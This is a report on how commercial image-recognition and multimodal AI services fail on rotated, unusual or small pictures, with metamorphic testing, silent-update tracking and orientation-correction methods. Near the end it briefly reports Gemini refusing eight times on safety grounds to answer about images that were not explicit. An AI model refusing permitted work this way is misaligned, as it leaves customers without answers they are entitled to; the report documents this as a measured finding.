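Part of the measured gap may come from the labels used to score answers. Dollar Street files each photograph under the item's purpose, so a straw mat that someone sleeps on appears under "bed". A service that answers "mat" has described the object correctly but may still get no credit. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) therefore adds each object's ordinary name and a description of its function. A customer running a shop wants the name "straw mat", while a charity assessing living conditions may want to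 know that the household has somewhere to sleep.

### Does rarity in training explain these failures?

A common explanation is that these pictures, like sideways photographs, are easy for people but rare in the training data. Some evidence supports this. In the tests by Abbas and Deny, networks trained on very large collections were usually the most accurate on unusual poses. But the best network was trained on 300 million pictures and beat others trained on 3.6 billion, possibly because its training included rotated and distorted copies.

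Outsiders can rarely check the explanation for commercial services, because providers do not publish their training pictures. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6% of the people in one standard collection of faces and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. But researchers used those collections for testing, and the companies may have trained their services on other pictures.

Rarity is also a poor explanation for the sheep on empty hillsides, since photographs of grass without sheep are common. The service seems to have learned too strong a link between sheep and grass, which often appear together. Multimodal models can make a similar mistake when they count. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of birds and mammals that had been altered to give each animal an extra leg. When asked how many legs the animal had, the models were right 2.12% of the time on average,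 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was never right. The paper concludes that they mostly relied on what they had memorised about animals instead of inspecting the legs. Animals with an extra leg are certainly rare, but the models' knowledge of normal animals seems to have caused the errors. A factory that uses a model to check for extra or missing parts could have the same problem.

People do not find all of these pictures easy. They need time to recognise some unusual poses, and they may disagree about whether a straw mat is a bed. Buolamwini and Gebru did not measure how well people could judge gender from the portraits alone. They determined the correct answers partly from names and titles, which the services did not receive.

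Multimodal models have improved most clearly at recognizing objects in unusual poses, at least in Google's case, and at reading rotated documents. In 2025 tests, they still had trouble with unexpected objects, small objects and faulty photographs. The audits of faces and household goods tested older services, so they can't show whether switching to a multimodal model would close the gaps they found.

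Newer models also have weaknesses that are hard to predict from what people find difficult. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) compared how well Claude Opus, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 read grids of text characters and grids of plain filled squares. It used a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and invented marks. All three did much better with text, by 34 points for Gemini and 54 for Claude. Even when no more than a fifth of the grid was filled, the average scores for squares were 68 for Gemini, 44 for ChatGPT and 30 for Claude. A form on which people shade boxes may therefore be harder for these models to read than one on which they write letters.

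## How can an outsider find a systematic failure, and how long does the finding hold?

A customer who cannot look inside a service can still send it carefully chosen pictures and compare the answers. The providers' lists of limitations are a good starting point, because they include kinds of pictures the providers already know are difficult.

### What providers disclose

In October 2026 OpenAI still listed rotated and upside-down text and images among its models' limitations. The list also included small text, text in non-Latin alphabets, graphs that use colours or dashes to tell lines apart, panoramic and fisheye pictures, counting, and tasks that need exact positions, such as reading a chessboard.

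The table compares this list with Anthropic's *Vision*, Google's Gemini guide, and AWS's *Image understanding limitations*, which covers Amazon's Nova multimodal models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) | Amazon (Nova) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated pictures | May misinterpret them | May make mistakes | Advises checking the rotation | No warning |
| Small text or pictures | Advises enlarging text | May make mistakes under 200 pixels | Offers a higher resolution setting | Advises cropping to enlarge text |
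| Counting | Approximate | Approximate, especially for many small objects | No warning | Approximate, especially for many small objects |
| Exact positions | Struggles | Approximate | No warning | Limited |

The lack of a warning doesn't show that a model copes well. Amazon's list doesn't mention rotation, but perhaps nobody at Amazon tested it or thought it worth listing. Google puts its advice on rotation among its tips, while the guide's "Limitations" section covers only the number of files and the cost of processing them.

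The warnings also change slowly. Anthropic used almost the same words about rotated pictures in August 2025, several models earlier. A customer can't tell from the warning whether newer models still have the problem or nobody has revised the wording.

OpenAI and Anthropic say that their models do not receive a file's metadata. The models therefore cannot read the orientation tag, but the provider's software might apply the tag before discarding the metadata. To find out, a customer has to upload the two copies described earlier.

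Some providers describe conditions a service is meant to withstand. AWS's *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID* covers a service that reads American driving licences and passports. It says the service is designed to read text despite glossy laminate, wear from being carried in a pocket, poor light, poor focus and a hand covering part of the document. A customer can test this by photographing the same licence flat on a desk and then with a thumb over one edge.

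None of these statements gives an error rate. To test "may misinterpret rotated images", a customer has to make it more specific, for example "On our receipts, a quarter turn lowers the share of totals that the model reads correctly by at least five percentage points." A test could show this claim to be false because it specifies the pictures, the change, the task and the size of the effect.

An outsider can test companies' advice in the same way. Google recommends placing the question before the picture, while Anthropic recommends the reverse. A customer who uses both companies' models can send each the same pictures in both orders and see whether the order makes any difference.

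### Metamorphic testing

A metamorphic test changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Its advantage is that the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. For example, a programmer who doesn't know the sine of 37° can still check a calculator, because the sine of 143° must be the same. If the calculator gives two different numbers, at least one is wrong.

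For an image-recognition service, the test goes as follows:

1. **Choose a change that should not matter.** For a customer who wants to know what is in a photograph, a quarter turn is such a change.
2. **Choose the pictures.** They should come from the customer's own work. Pictures with no clear way up, such as a plate seen from above, can't reveal much about rotation.
3. **Make the altered copies.** A quarter turn loses nothing, but saving a JPEG again can, so the tester should save both copies in the same way. Neither copy should have an orientation tag, since the provider's software might use it to turn the picture back.
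4. **Send both copies** with the same model, settings and question, and send the upright copy a second time.
5. **Compare the answers**, using a rule chosen in advance for what counts as the same.
6. **Sort the disagreements** by hand.

Submitting a second upright copy of each photograph shows how much the answers vary when the picture stays the same. A multimodal model usually picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Google says that Gemini's answers can vary slightly even at a temperature of 0, where it always picks the most probable token. If two upright copies get different answers 3% of the time, and an upright and a turned copy 22% of the time, rotation probably causes most of the disagreement in the second comparison. The test has mostly measured randomness if those figures are 20% and 22%.

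The rule for comparing answers can change the result a great deal. A program that compares words exactly will count "car" and "automobile" as a disagreement. Whether "animal" is an acceptable answer for a goose depends on what the customer does with the label. The similarity index that Apte and colleagues used on Google's labels, for example, treats a vaguer label as a lost one.

The next step is to sort the differences into harmless changes in wording and real errors. In most real errors, the service will be wrong about the rotated copy, but sometimes it will be wrong about the upright one. It may also get both wrong in different ways, which suggests that the picture is difficult in either orientation.

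### Consistency is not accuracy

Metamorphic testing finds only errors that appear or disappear when the tester changes the picture. A service would pass if it answered "photograph" to every picture, or if it called every goose a duck at every angle. A customer therefore also needs to check some of the matching answers against what the pictures show.

The test can also raise false alarms, because rotation should change some answers. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and an arrow pointing left points down after a 90° counterclockwise turn. The tester therefore has to write down the expected answer for each kind of picture before running the test.

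Boxes should move with the picture, so the tester can calculate where each one should end up. If positions and sizes are measured as fractions of the picture, then after a 90° counterclockwise turn the new left edge is the old top edge, the new top edge is 1 − left − width, and width and height swap. The lighthouse's box from the first section, with left 0.40, top 0.10, width 0.15 and height 0.60, should become left 0.10, top 0.45, width 0.60 and height 0.15. The tester then measures how much the service's box overlaps the expected one.

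### A paired test on 200 photographs

Suppose a customer sends 200 photographs to a service, each once upright and once sideways, and checks all 400 answers by hand. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Sideways copy right | Sideways copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright copy right | 148 | 40 | 188 |
| Upright copy wrong | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

The service gets 188 of the upright copies right (94%) and 152 of the sideways ones (76%), a drop of 18 percentage points.

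Of the 200 photographs, the service got 148 right both ways and 8 wrong both ways, so these don't affect the drop in accuracy. Of the other 44, 40 went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right, which gives a drop of (40 − 4) ÷ 200 = 0.18.

With only 200 photographs, the true drop could be somewhat larger or smaller. If *b* is the number that got worse, *c* the number that got better and *n* the total, the standard error of the drop is

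√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

which here is √(44 − 6.48) ÷ 200 = 0.031. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 6 points either way, so the drop is probably between 12 and 24 points.

McNemar's test checks whether chance alone could explain the result. If rotation made no difference, a photograph whose result changed would be as likely to get better as worse, so the 44 should split roughly into 22 and 22. The test statistic is

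(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 36² ÷ 44 ≈ 29.5

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance about one time in 20, and a value as high as 29.5 less than one time in ten million.

Testing the same 200 photographs upright and sideways makes the interval only slightly narrower here. Two different sets of 200 would have given an interval of about ±7 points. More usefully, reusing the photographs gives the customer 40 that the service recognised upright but not sideways, and the customer can look for what they have in common.

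Without checking any answers, the customer would have seen only that some pairs disagreed. If the service gave the same wrong answer twice for all 8 photographs it got wrong both ways, it would have been consistent on 156 of the 200, or 78%. That is close to its accuracy on sideways copies, but only by coincidence. If it had given the same wrong answer twice for 60 photographs and been right both ways on 96, consistency would still be 78%, while accuracy on sideways copies would be 50%.

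The interval allows only for the luck of the draw, and it applies only to photographs like those in the test.

### Finding failures that nobody suspected

To write a metamorphic test, a customer must already suspect a particular kind of failure. Nobody would have thought of testing for sheep on empty hillsides before someone noticed a service reporting them, so customers also need ways to find failures that nobody suspects yet.

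**Grouping errors.** A customer who has already checked some answers can look for features that the errors share. Suppose 50 of the 200 photographs above show road signs, and these include 28 of the 40 whose answers got worse after rotation. Rotation then worsened the answers for 56% of the road-sign photographs but only 8% of the others.

A pattern found this way needs a second test on new photographs. If a customer compares 20 features that have no real effect, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

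Software can group the pictures when they have no descriptions. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a program, *Domino*, that turns each picture into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar pictures, and then searches for clusters with many errors. They tested it on 1,235 groups of pictures that a model was known to handle badly. It found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It works without access to the model's internals, but it needs pictures with known answers and can't find failures on kinds of pictures the customer hasn't collected.

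**Generating test pictures.** A tester can make pictures of situations that are rare in a collection. Alcorn and colleagues used computer models of objects in random poses, and *Vision Language Models are Biased* used pictures of animals with an extra leg. The tester knows the right answer in advance and can change one feature at a time.

Generated pictures can also make a problem look worse than it is. In tests by Abbas and Deny, accuracy fell much more on computer-generated objects in unusual poses than on real videos, though the videos contained less extreme views. A customer should therefore confirm a failure on real photographs before acting on it.

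*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool for finding a vision model's systematic failures. A person types a description, such as "a bicycle in the snow", and the tool fetches matching pictures from a very large web collection and runs the model under test on them. The person marks the wrong answers. The tool then fetches more pictures like the failures, and a language model suggests related descriptions to try next.

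The groups that people found with AdaVision had failure rates two to three times as high as those of the groups found by automatic clustering. The tool can find kinds of picture that the customer has never collected, but only if they are on the web and a person or the language model describes them. It could easily miss sideways photographs, because descriptions normally cover what a picture shows rather than its orientation, and most pictures on the web are upright.

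Several of these studies tested models that researchers could run themselves as often as they liked. Testing a commercial service on the same scale costs money for every picture, and the provider may update the service before the search ends.

Users' complaints revealed several of the faults described earlier, including the sideways PDF pages at OpenAI. In *AWS Rekognition moderation labels issue*, a customer found that close-up photographs of guns triggered Rekognition's warning labels only when the minimum confidence was below 4 out of 100, which was too low to use in practice. The customer was told that a future update would include work on this and was advised to use Rekognition's ordinary labels in the meantime, which did recognise the gun. A general warning about image quality would not have led a customer to test for this, because close-ups are usually easier to recognise.

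Users can identify a symptom more reliably than its cause. In *Data Extraction Accuracy Issues from Documents due to Image Orientation and OCR*, a Gemini 2.5 Flash customer reported that data extraction errors disappeared after they manually turned the document images upright. The customer concluded that a separate text-reading step was passing garbled text to the model, but could not see whether such a step exists.

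The customer's documents may have been at odd angles, which could explain why the report seems to contradict Goswami and colleagues. They found that the same model read sideways receipts almost as well as upright ones but did much worse on slanted pages, and the forum reply refers to pictures that are "rotated or skewed". A test limited to quarter turns could therefore have missed the problem.

User reports don't show how often a failure occurs, because nobody counts the pictures that worked. Failures that users cannot notice go unreported. Blind users often cannot check a description, and a company that sorts a million photographs automatically may never look at most of the labels.

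### Silent updates

A finding about a service is out of date once the provider changes the model. Providers often do this without telling customers, which this report calls a silent update. The address where customers send pictures and the format of the answers stay the same.

In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) tracked the responses of Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud Vision and Microsoft's Azure Computer Vision over 11 months, testing from April to August 2018 and again from November 2018 to March 2019. After a trial with 30 pictures, they sent two larger sets to each service 22 times, about eight days apart. One set had 1,650 photographs from the researchers' own collections, and the other had 5,000 from COCO, a public collection that researchers often use for testing.

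The top label usually stayed the same, but one service, which the paper calls only "A", changed it for 16.19% of the researchers' own photographs (about 267) and 5.85% of the COCO ones (about 293). The paper does not explain why the rates differ, but the difference is a reason for customers to test their own pictures instead of a public collection.

The figures count any change of wording, so they would include a switch from "car" to "automobile". Cummaudo and colleagues also did not check whether the new labels were better or worse. But a change of wording alone can make a customer's program fail. During the study, two services changed their capitalization, and a program that searched for "Dog" would then have missed "dog".

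Comparing one provider's answers with another's would have been a poor way to notice a change. All three services gave the same top label for only 2.73% of the researchers' photographs and 4.68% of those from COCO. In many cases the labels differed but were all correct. For one picture, they were "carrot", "indoor" and "spoon".

The researchers also uploaded a picture consisting of one white pixel. Service A returned labels including "microwave oven", "sky" and "black", with scores between 51% and 95%. This is an easy way to test whether a service returns confident labels for a picture that contains nothing, such as a photograph that failed to upload properly.

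### Changes between 2020 and 2022

For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) collected 1,761,417 answers from commercial image, speech and text services. They covered six tasks, with three services for each, and tested the services on the same datasets again after one or two years. They had the correct answers, so they could measure whether the services improved. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset.

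The largest changes were in labelling photographs. Chen and colleagues sent 123,287 COCO photographs to Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, Everypixel, in October 2020 and again in February 2022. They calculated accuracy by dividing the number of correct labels returned by the number of different labels in the service's answer and the correct answer combined. If a photograph shows a dog, a ball and a person, and the service returns "dog", "ball" and "car", the score is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

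| | Change in accuracy on COCO, 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Up 10% |
| Google | Up 1% |
| Everypixel | Down more than 20% |

Everypixel was more accurate than Google in 2020 but less accurate in 2022, so a customer who chose it in 2020 after a careful test would have had the worse of the two services two years later. Everypixel gave the same set of labels in both years for fewer than 30% of the photographs.

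Everypixel's average confidence score rose even as its accuracy fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the update removed low-scoring labels, some of which were correct. For example, if a service returns three labels with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, dropping the last one raises the average from 0.7 to 0.85 but may lose a correct label. A customer who watched only the scores would have thought the service was improving.

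An improvement in overall accuracy can hide a new problem. Microsoft's service became more accurate overall, but the gap in its accuracy between photographs of men and of women widened. An update could similarly improve results for upright photographs and worsen them for sideways ones. Customers therefore need to record results separately for each kind of picture.

Many of a service's answers can also change with little change in its accuracy. On one collection of faces, about 3% of Microsoft's emotion labels changed while its accuracy stayed almost exactly the same, so the update must have introduced about as many errors as it fixed. Overall, though, the emotion-recognition services hardly changed. How long a test result stays valid seems to depend heavily on the task and the provider.

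The main collection covers each service on only two or three dates, so it can't show when a change happened or whether there were several. Chen and colleagues repeated part of the work after six months, with services that find names in text and services that read text in pictures. Three of the six services had already changed significantly.

Some of the apparent changes may be random variation. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) left out one of the speech collections because it contained duplicate entries with different answers from the same provider in the same period. Such variation, found there in speech and not photographs, could hardly explain a change as large as Everypixel's, but it is another reason to send some pictures twice on the same day.

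### What fixing a version now offers

Cummaudo and colleagues asked providers to let customers keep using the model from a particular date. Providers of multimodal models now offer something close to this. OpenAI's guide refers to a version of GPT-4.1 mini dated 14 April 2025, and Anthropic lists models with dated names, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101. Choosing a dated version, which developers call pinning, should prevent the model from changing between requests.

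Some model names, such as claude-opus-5-5 and those of Anthropic's other newer models, don't include a date, so a customer has to check the provider's documentation to learn whether the name always refers to the same version. Rekognition's responses include a version number, so a customer can detect a change after it has happened.

Pinning the model may not keep the image processing that comes before it the same. In a June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Images and vision*, the limit for GPT-5.2's "high" setting was 1,536 patches. By October, the published limit for the same model name was 6,144. A phone photograph of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels would shrink to 1,408 by 1,056 under the June rules, but only to 2,048 by 1,536 under the October rules. A road sign 60 pixels wide in the original would be about 21 pixels wide in June and 30 in October, which could decide whether the model can read it.

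OpenAI may have changed the service or only corrected its description. A customer can't tell which from the two documents, but could have found out by sending the same small text every week.

Results can also depend on the route by which requests reach the model. Lucio's *Google Does Not Serve All Models Equally* reports that on 15 December 2025, requests with pictures consistently got irrelevant answers through one of Google's routes but correct answers through another, Vertex. This is an unconfirmed account from one company that uses Google's models, but the company published its code so that others could repeat the test.

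Pinned versions also expire. By October 2026, 14 months after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had scheduled it, o1 and o3 for shutdown. Once GPT-5 is shut down, its RotBench results will apply to a model that customers can no longer use, and anyone who relied on it will have to test its replacement. Until then, pinning preserves the model's strengths and its faults, including any trouble with sideways pictures.

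### How often to repeat a test

Cummaudo and colleagues advise customers to build a set of pictures typical of their own work and run it through the service "frequently". The six-month results from Chen and colleagues suggest that twice a year is not often enough for a service without pinned versions.

The requests are cheap. Anthropic puts the cost of processing a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with Claude Opus 5.5 at about $5.18 per thousand pictures. The paired test on 200 photographs needs 400 requests, or about $2, plus a little for the text of the questions and answers. Checking the answers takes much longer than sending the requests, but a customer who keeps the answers from an earlier run only has to check the ones that changed.

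A small set is enough to notice a large update. If an update changes the answer for a share *p* of pictures, the chance that at least one of *n* test pictures reveals it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a change affects 5.85% of pictures, as it did for the COCO photographs in the first study, a customer testing 50 pictures would detect it 95% of the time. If it affects only 1%, the chance of detecting it with 50 pictures falls to 39%, and the customer would need about 300 to get back to 95%.

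These figures apply when the test set has the same mix of pictures as the customer's work. If an update affects only sideways photographs and the set has none, repeating the test will not reveal the change. The set should therefore include more pictures of each kind the service is known to handle poorly than a random sample would contain.

The longer a customer waits between tests, the more pictures it processes before noticing a change. Suppose a customer sends 1,000 pictures a day and an update changes 5.85% of the answers, or about 59 a day. If the customer tests every 30 days, an update goes unnoticed for 15 days on average, during which nearly 900 answers change. Testing weekly reduces that number to about 200.

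Most customers could reasonably send the same 50 to 100 pictures every week and run the full paired test whenever the answers change, the provider announces a new model, or they switch to a new one. Customers using a pinned model can send the pictures less often, but the check is still worthwhile because resizing and routing can change. Customers for whom errors have serious consequences should test more often.

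If a customer uses the same test pictures for years and the provider trains on them, the service might improve on those pictures and nowhere else. Anthropic says it does not train on uploaded images, but other providers' terms vary. A customer can guard against the problem by replacing some of the pictures each time and running the old and new ones together once.

For each run, the customer should record the date, the model name, the route, the settings, the exact question and the full answers. Otherwise, a later change in any of these could look like a change in the model.

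## What can a customer do when the model cannot be changed?

A customer who cannot change a service's model can still change the pictures they send and choose which answers to accept. The cheapest remedy takes a few lines of code, and the most expensive is paying people to look at the pictures.

### Turning the pixels before uploading

The customer's program should read the orientation tag, rotate the pixels as the tag specifies, and then delete the tag. If the tag stays in the file, a provider that also applies tags will rotate the picture a second time. The exif_transpose function in Pillow, a widely used Python image library, does all of this. It has to run before any step that might delete the metadata, such as resizing.

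Using the orientation tag can't help with a picture that has no tag, such as most scans and screenshots, or one whose tag is wrong. Shi and Gong (2026), in *Which Way Is Up?*, found both problems in ETH3D, a standard collection of test photographs. It includes 34 sideways photographs, all tagged as upright in the camera's original files. The copies that researchers normally use have no tags.

Applying a tag can also turn an upright photograph the wrong way. Shi and Gong found one such case among 812 photographs in another collection. At least 40 others displayed correctly only when their tags were applied, so applying the tags was still much better than ignoring them.

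Turning a photograph by 90° also swaps its width and height, which causes trouble if later software forces all photographs into the same shape. Shi and Gong tested five models that work out camera positions from sets of 12 photographs. One scored 0.80 out of 1 with some photographs sideways but 0.66 after they were turned upright, because its software stretched every photograph to the shape of the first. A customer whose program needs a fixed shape should add blank borders to photographs instead of stretching or cropping them.

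### Correcting street photographs

If the tag is missing or wrong, software has to work out the rotation from the picture itself. Apte and colleagues built a corrector that does this and placed it in front of Google Cloud Vision. They further trained ResNet50, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, on 41,372 street photographs. A program rotated each photograph by a known angle during training, so nobody had to label the angles by hand. The network predicts one of 360 angles, one degree apart, and the corrector rotates the picture back by that angle.

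The network was sometimes wrong by 180°, which left the "corrected" photograph upside down. This is an easy mistake with street scenes, because the sides of a building are vertical either way up. Apte and colleagues therefore ran each corrected photograph through the network again. If the first pass had left it upside down, the second should detect the 180° rotation and correct it.

The second pass helps only if the network recognises an upside-down photograph more reliably than it recognised the original angle. It could also spoil a photograph that the first pass had corrected. Apte and colleagues did not report how often the second pass helped or did harm. Correction restored most of Google's original labels, but the researchers trained and tested the corrector on the same kind of picture, so a customer who sends product photographs would probably have to retrain it.

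### Correcting documents

Goswami and colleagues built a detector for rotated documents from part of Phi-3.5-Vision, an open Microsoft model. The detector cuts a page into as many as 16 squares of 336 by 336 pixels and adds a shrunken copy of the whole page. The model's encoder converts each piece into a list of 1,024 numbers. A small network uses the average of these lists to choose one of four angles, or one of twelve in another version. Cutting up the page preserves the detail of the letters. The twelve-angle version identified the correct angle for 98% of 50 scanned forms with the full method, but only 60% with a single square per page.

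The detector was right 96.8% of the time on English pages in the four usual orientations. It made 2 errors on 347 receipts but 25 on 500 computer-generated pages, where the text was often off-centre or had wide margins. It was right 92.7% of the time on pages in 11 Indian languages, while a version trained only on English documents scored 77.4%. A customer therefore needs a detector trained on the scripts that appear in its documents.

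The table shows how correction changed the share of four items that each program read correctly on the receipts described earlier.

| | Mixed orientations | Mixed, after correction | All upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | 15.6% | 63.1% | 64.5% |
| Tesseract | 24.1% | 49.0% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.8% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6% | 60.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 35.9% | 36.1% |
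| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.7% | 70.1% | 70.1% |

Correction restored most or all of the lost accuracy in every case, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had lost very little. It improved by 0.4 percentage points, or about 6 of the 1,388 items. A customer who uses Flash to read receipts has almost no reason to run a detector that takes half a second per page on an expensive Nvidia chip.

Flash gained much more on slanted pages. On the Indian-language pages at twelve angles, correcting the rotation cut its error score from 66.4 to 53.7, still above the 35.0 it scored on upright pages. Several other programs regained nearly all their lost accuracy on the same pages, so the detector's mistakes can't explain why Flash did not.

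The results for the computer-generated pages are harder to trust. Six of the nine programs have exactly the same error score on the corrected pages as on the upright ones, which is unlikely if the detector got 25 of the 500 pages wrong.

### When correction does more harm than good

A corrector will turn some upright photographs by mistake. Since most photographs are upright, even a low rate of such mistakes can cancel the benefit.

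Suppose a customer sends 10,000 photographs, 5% of them sideways, and the service is right on 94% of upright photographs and 76% of sideways ones, as in the paired test above. Without correction, it gets 9,500 × 0.94 + 500 × 0.76 = 9,310 right, or 93.1%.

Now suppose a corrector fixes 96% of the sideways photographs (480) and wrongly turns 1% of the upright ones (95). The service then receives 9,885 upright photographs and 115 sideways ones. It gets 9,885 × 0.94 + 115 × 0.76 ≈ 9,379 right, or 93.8%.

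If the corrector wrongly turns 5% of the upright photographs, it spoils 475 and fixes 480, so almost nothing is gained. In general, if *s* is the share of photographs that are sideways and *r* the share of those that the corrector fixes, the gain vanishes when the share of upright photographs it wrongly turns reaches

*r* × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

which here is 0.96 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 5.05%. The service's accuracy does not appear in the formula. It affects how much the customer gains or loses, but not where the gain turns into a loss.

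The calculation assumes that the service is no more accurate on wrongly turned photographs than on other sideways ones. This may be too pessimistic, because a corrector is most likely to be wrong about pictures with no clear way up, and turning those may have little effect on the service's accuracy.

Shi and Gong measured these rates for two free correctors, using photographs taken for 3D reconstruction. The last column applies their rates to the 10,000 photographs above.

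| | Sideways photographs fixed | Upright photographs wrongly turned | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| check_orientation | 98% | 3% | 37 |
| deep-image-orientation-detection | 96% | 5% | 1 |

Both correctors would do harm if only 2.6% of the photographs were sideways, as in Open Images, because their error rates are above the level of about 2.6% at which the gain would then disappear. Shi and Gong also ran both correctors on sets with no rotated photographs, and every model they tested became less accurate.

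G3T, a model that estimates which direction is down, worked better. It left all 407 upright photographs unchanged and fixed 97% of those turned sideways. But it fixed only 15% of upside-down photographs, so a customer would need a separate check for those.

A customer can also avoid many false corrections by running the corrector only on photographs without a reliable tag. In an invented example, 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs have no tag, and 400 of these are sideways. The second corrector in the table would fix 384 of the sideways photographs and spoil 30 of the 600 upright ones, which gives about 64 extra correct answers instead of 1. With scanned documents, the customer can also consider the pages together, because if one page of a scan is sideways, the others usually are too.

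### Asking the model about four copies

Asking a multimodal model which way up a picture is may not work reliably. In *Worse OCR on rotated Text*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer reported that GPT-4o gave random answers when asked how to turn a picture to make its text horizontal. Another suggested finding the text with EasyOCR, a free text-reading program, and using the angle of the box around it. But you can't tell from the box alone whether the text is upside down.

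Niu and colleagues got better estimates of a picture's rotation by asking the model about four copies of it, turned by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Their program asks about each copy separately, subtracts the extra turn from each answer, and takes the most common result.

Suppose the picture is rotated by 270°, and the model mistakes 270° for 90° but gets the other angles right. Angles repeat every 360°, so −90° is the same as 270°.

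| Extra turn | Copy's true angle | Model's answer | Answer minus extra turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 270° | 90° | 90° |
| 90° | 0° | 0° | 270° |
| 180° | 90° | 90° | 270° |
| 270° | 180° | 180° | 270° |

The votes are 90°, 270°, 270° and 270°, so the majority is right even though the model was wrong about the original picture. If the model also mistook 90° for 270°, the third vote would change to 90°, producing a tie.

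With GPT-4o, voting raised accuracy on pictures at 270° from 21% to 86%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the small open model, improved from 15% to 52% at 270° but fell from 95% to 54% on upright pictures. Voting makes accuracy roughly equal at all four angles because the model receives the same four copies whatever the picture's original orientation.

This is a poor choice for a customer whose photographs are mostly upright. Even with voting, GPT-4o was wrong about 14% of upright pictures, well over the 5% at which correction stops being worthwhile in the example above. That rate comes from 50 pictures chosen for their subtle clues, so it should be lower on ordinary photographs. With a single question, GPT-4o recognised 99% of upright pictures in the larger, 300-picture RotBench set, but Niu and colleagues did not test voting on that set.

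Voting also takes four requests per picture, plus one for the customer's real question, and it works only if the possible angles are known in advance. If a photograph were rotated by 30°, its four copies would be at 30°, 120°, 210° and 300°. None of these is upright or upside down, the orientations GPT-4o recognises best, and none of the four angles offered as answers would be correct. Covering steps of 30° would take 12 requests per picture, and covering steps of one degree would take 360.

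Once the customer knows the angle, they should rotate the picture with ordinary software, because the small models that Wang and colleagues tested could rarely work out the result of a rotation.

### Disagreement as a warning

Customers can also use altered copies of a picture to identify which answers to doubt. *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries* (Pitas and Arbel, 2024) proposes a way to do this when a service returns a label without a score. The customer sends several randomly rotated copies of the picture and counts how many get the same label as the original. In the paper's example, two of three copies are labelled "giraffe" and one "gorilla", which suggests a confidence of about 67%.

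To improve on the raw share, Pitas and Arbel convert it with a formula. If *p* is the share of copies that get the original label, the confidence is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × *z*))

where *z* is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion *p* of the area to its left. The customer sets *a* by trying different values on pictures with known answers. If 8 of 10 copies agree, *z* is 0.84, and with *a* = 1 the confidence is 0.70. With *a* = 2 it would be 0.84.

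Pitas and Arbel tested the method on networks they could run themselves, but used only the top label, as if the networks were closed. They measured how often a correct answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one; 50% would be chance. With ten rotated copies of each small photograph from the CIFAR-100 collection, the figure was between 78% and 81%. With only two copies of each ImageNet photograph, it was between 59% and 66%. The signal is useful, but weak when the customer can send only a few requests.

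If the model makes the same error on every copy, the method misses it, as a metamorphic test would, and the formula gives a confidence of 1.

### Do confidence scores fall on rotated pictures?

A customer's program can also abstain by discarding answers with low confidence scores and leaving those pictures undecided or passing them on. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gives two conditions for this to work. Raising the confidence threshold has to reduce errors among the remaining answers, and confidence has to fall when the evidence gets worse. Otherwise, a threshold that works on ordinary pictures can give a false sense of security on poor ones.

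Confidence scores tend to fall on rotated pictures, as they did in Apte and colleagues' test of Google's service. In *Fine-grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks* (2020), a small network's confidence in a handwritten 1 fell from 99% to 74% after a slight rotation, though this was only one image.

The fall in confidence is not always large or consistent enough to be a good warning. Shi and Gong compared rotated and upright photographs from the same sets for the two models that rotation harmed most. The rotated photograph had the lower confidence in 70% of comparisons for one model and 62% for the other, compared with 50% by chance. These models reconstruct scenes rather than label pictures, so the figures may not apply to commercial services.

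To see what 70% would mean in practice, suppose the scores for upright and sideways photographs follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches only half of the sideways photographs would also catch about 23% of the upright ones. With 9,500 upright and 500 sideways photographs, the customer would set aside about 2,430, of which only 250 would be sideways.

Multimodal models sometimes abstain by themselves when a picture is severely distorted, as *Know What You do not Know* (2025) found in tests of GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. A customer would usually want this, but Gemini also refused to answer eight times on safety grounds, although none of the pictures was explicit. A customer's program should therefore record refusals separately and not treat them as proof that a picture is unreadable or unsuitable.

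### Would a second service catch the error?

A second service helps most if it fails on different pictures. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* examined this using answers Chen and colleagues collected from commercial services between 2020 and 2022. On one collection of faces, the three services that labelled emotions were wrong 15.6%, 31.6% and 32.3% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 0.156 × 0.316 × 0.323 = 1.6% of the faces. All three actually failed on 6.6%, about four times as many.

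The most accurate service made 42% of its errors (6.6 of every 15.6) on faces that both other services also got wrong. At least one of them got the remaining 58% right, but a customer would still have to work out which service to believe.

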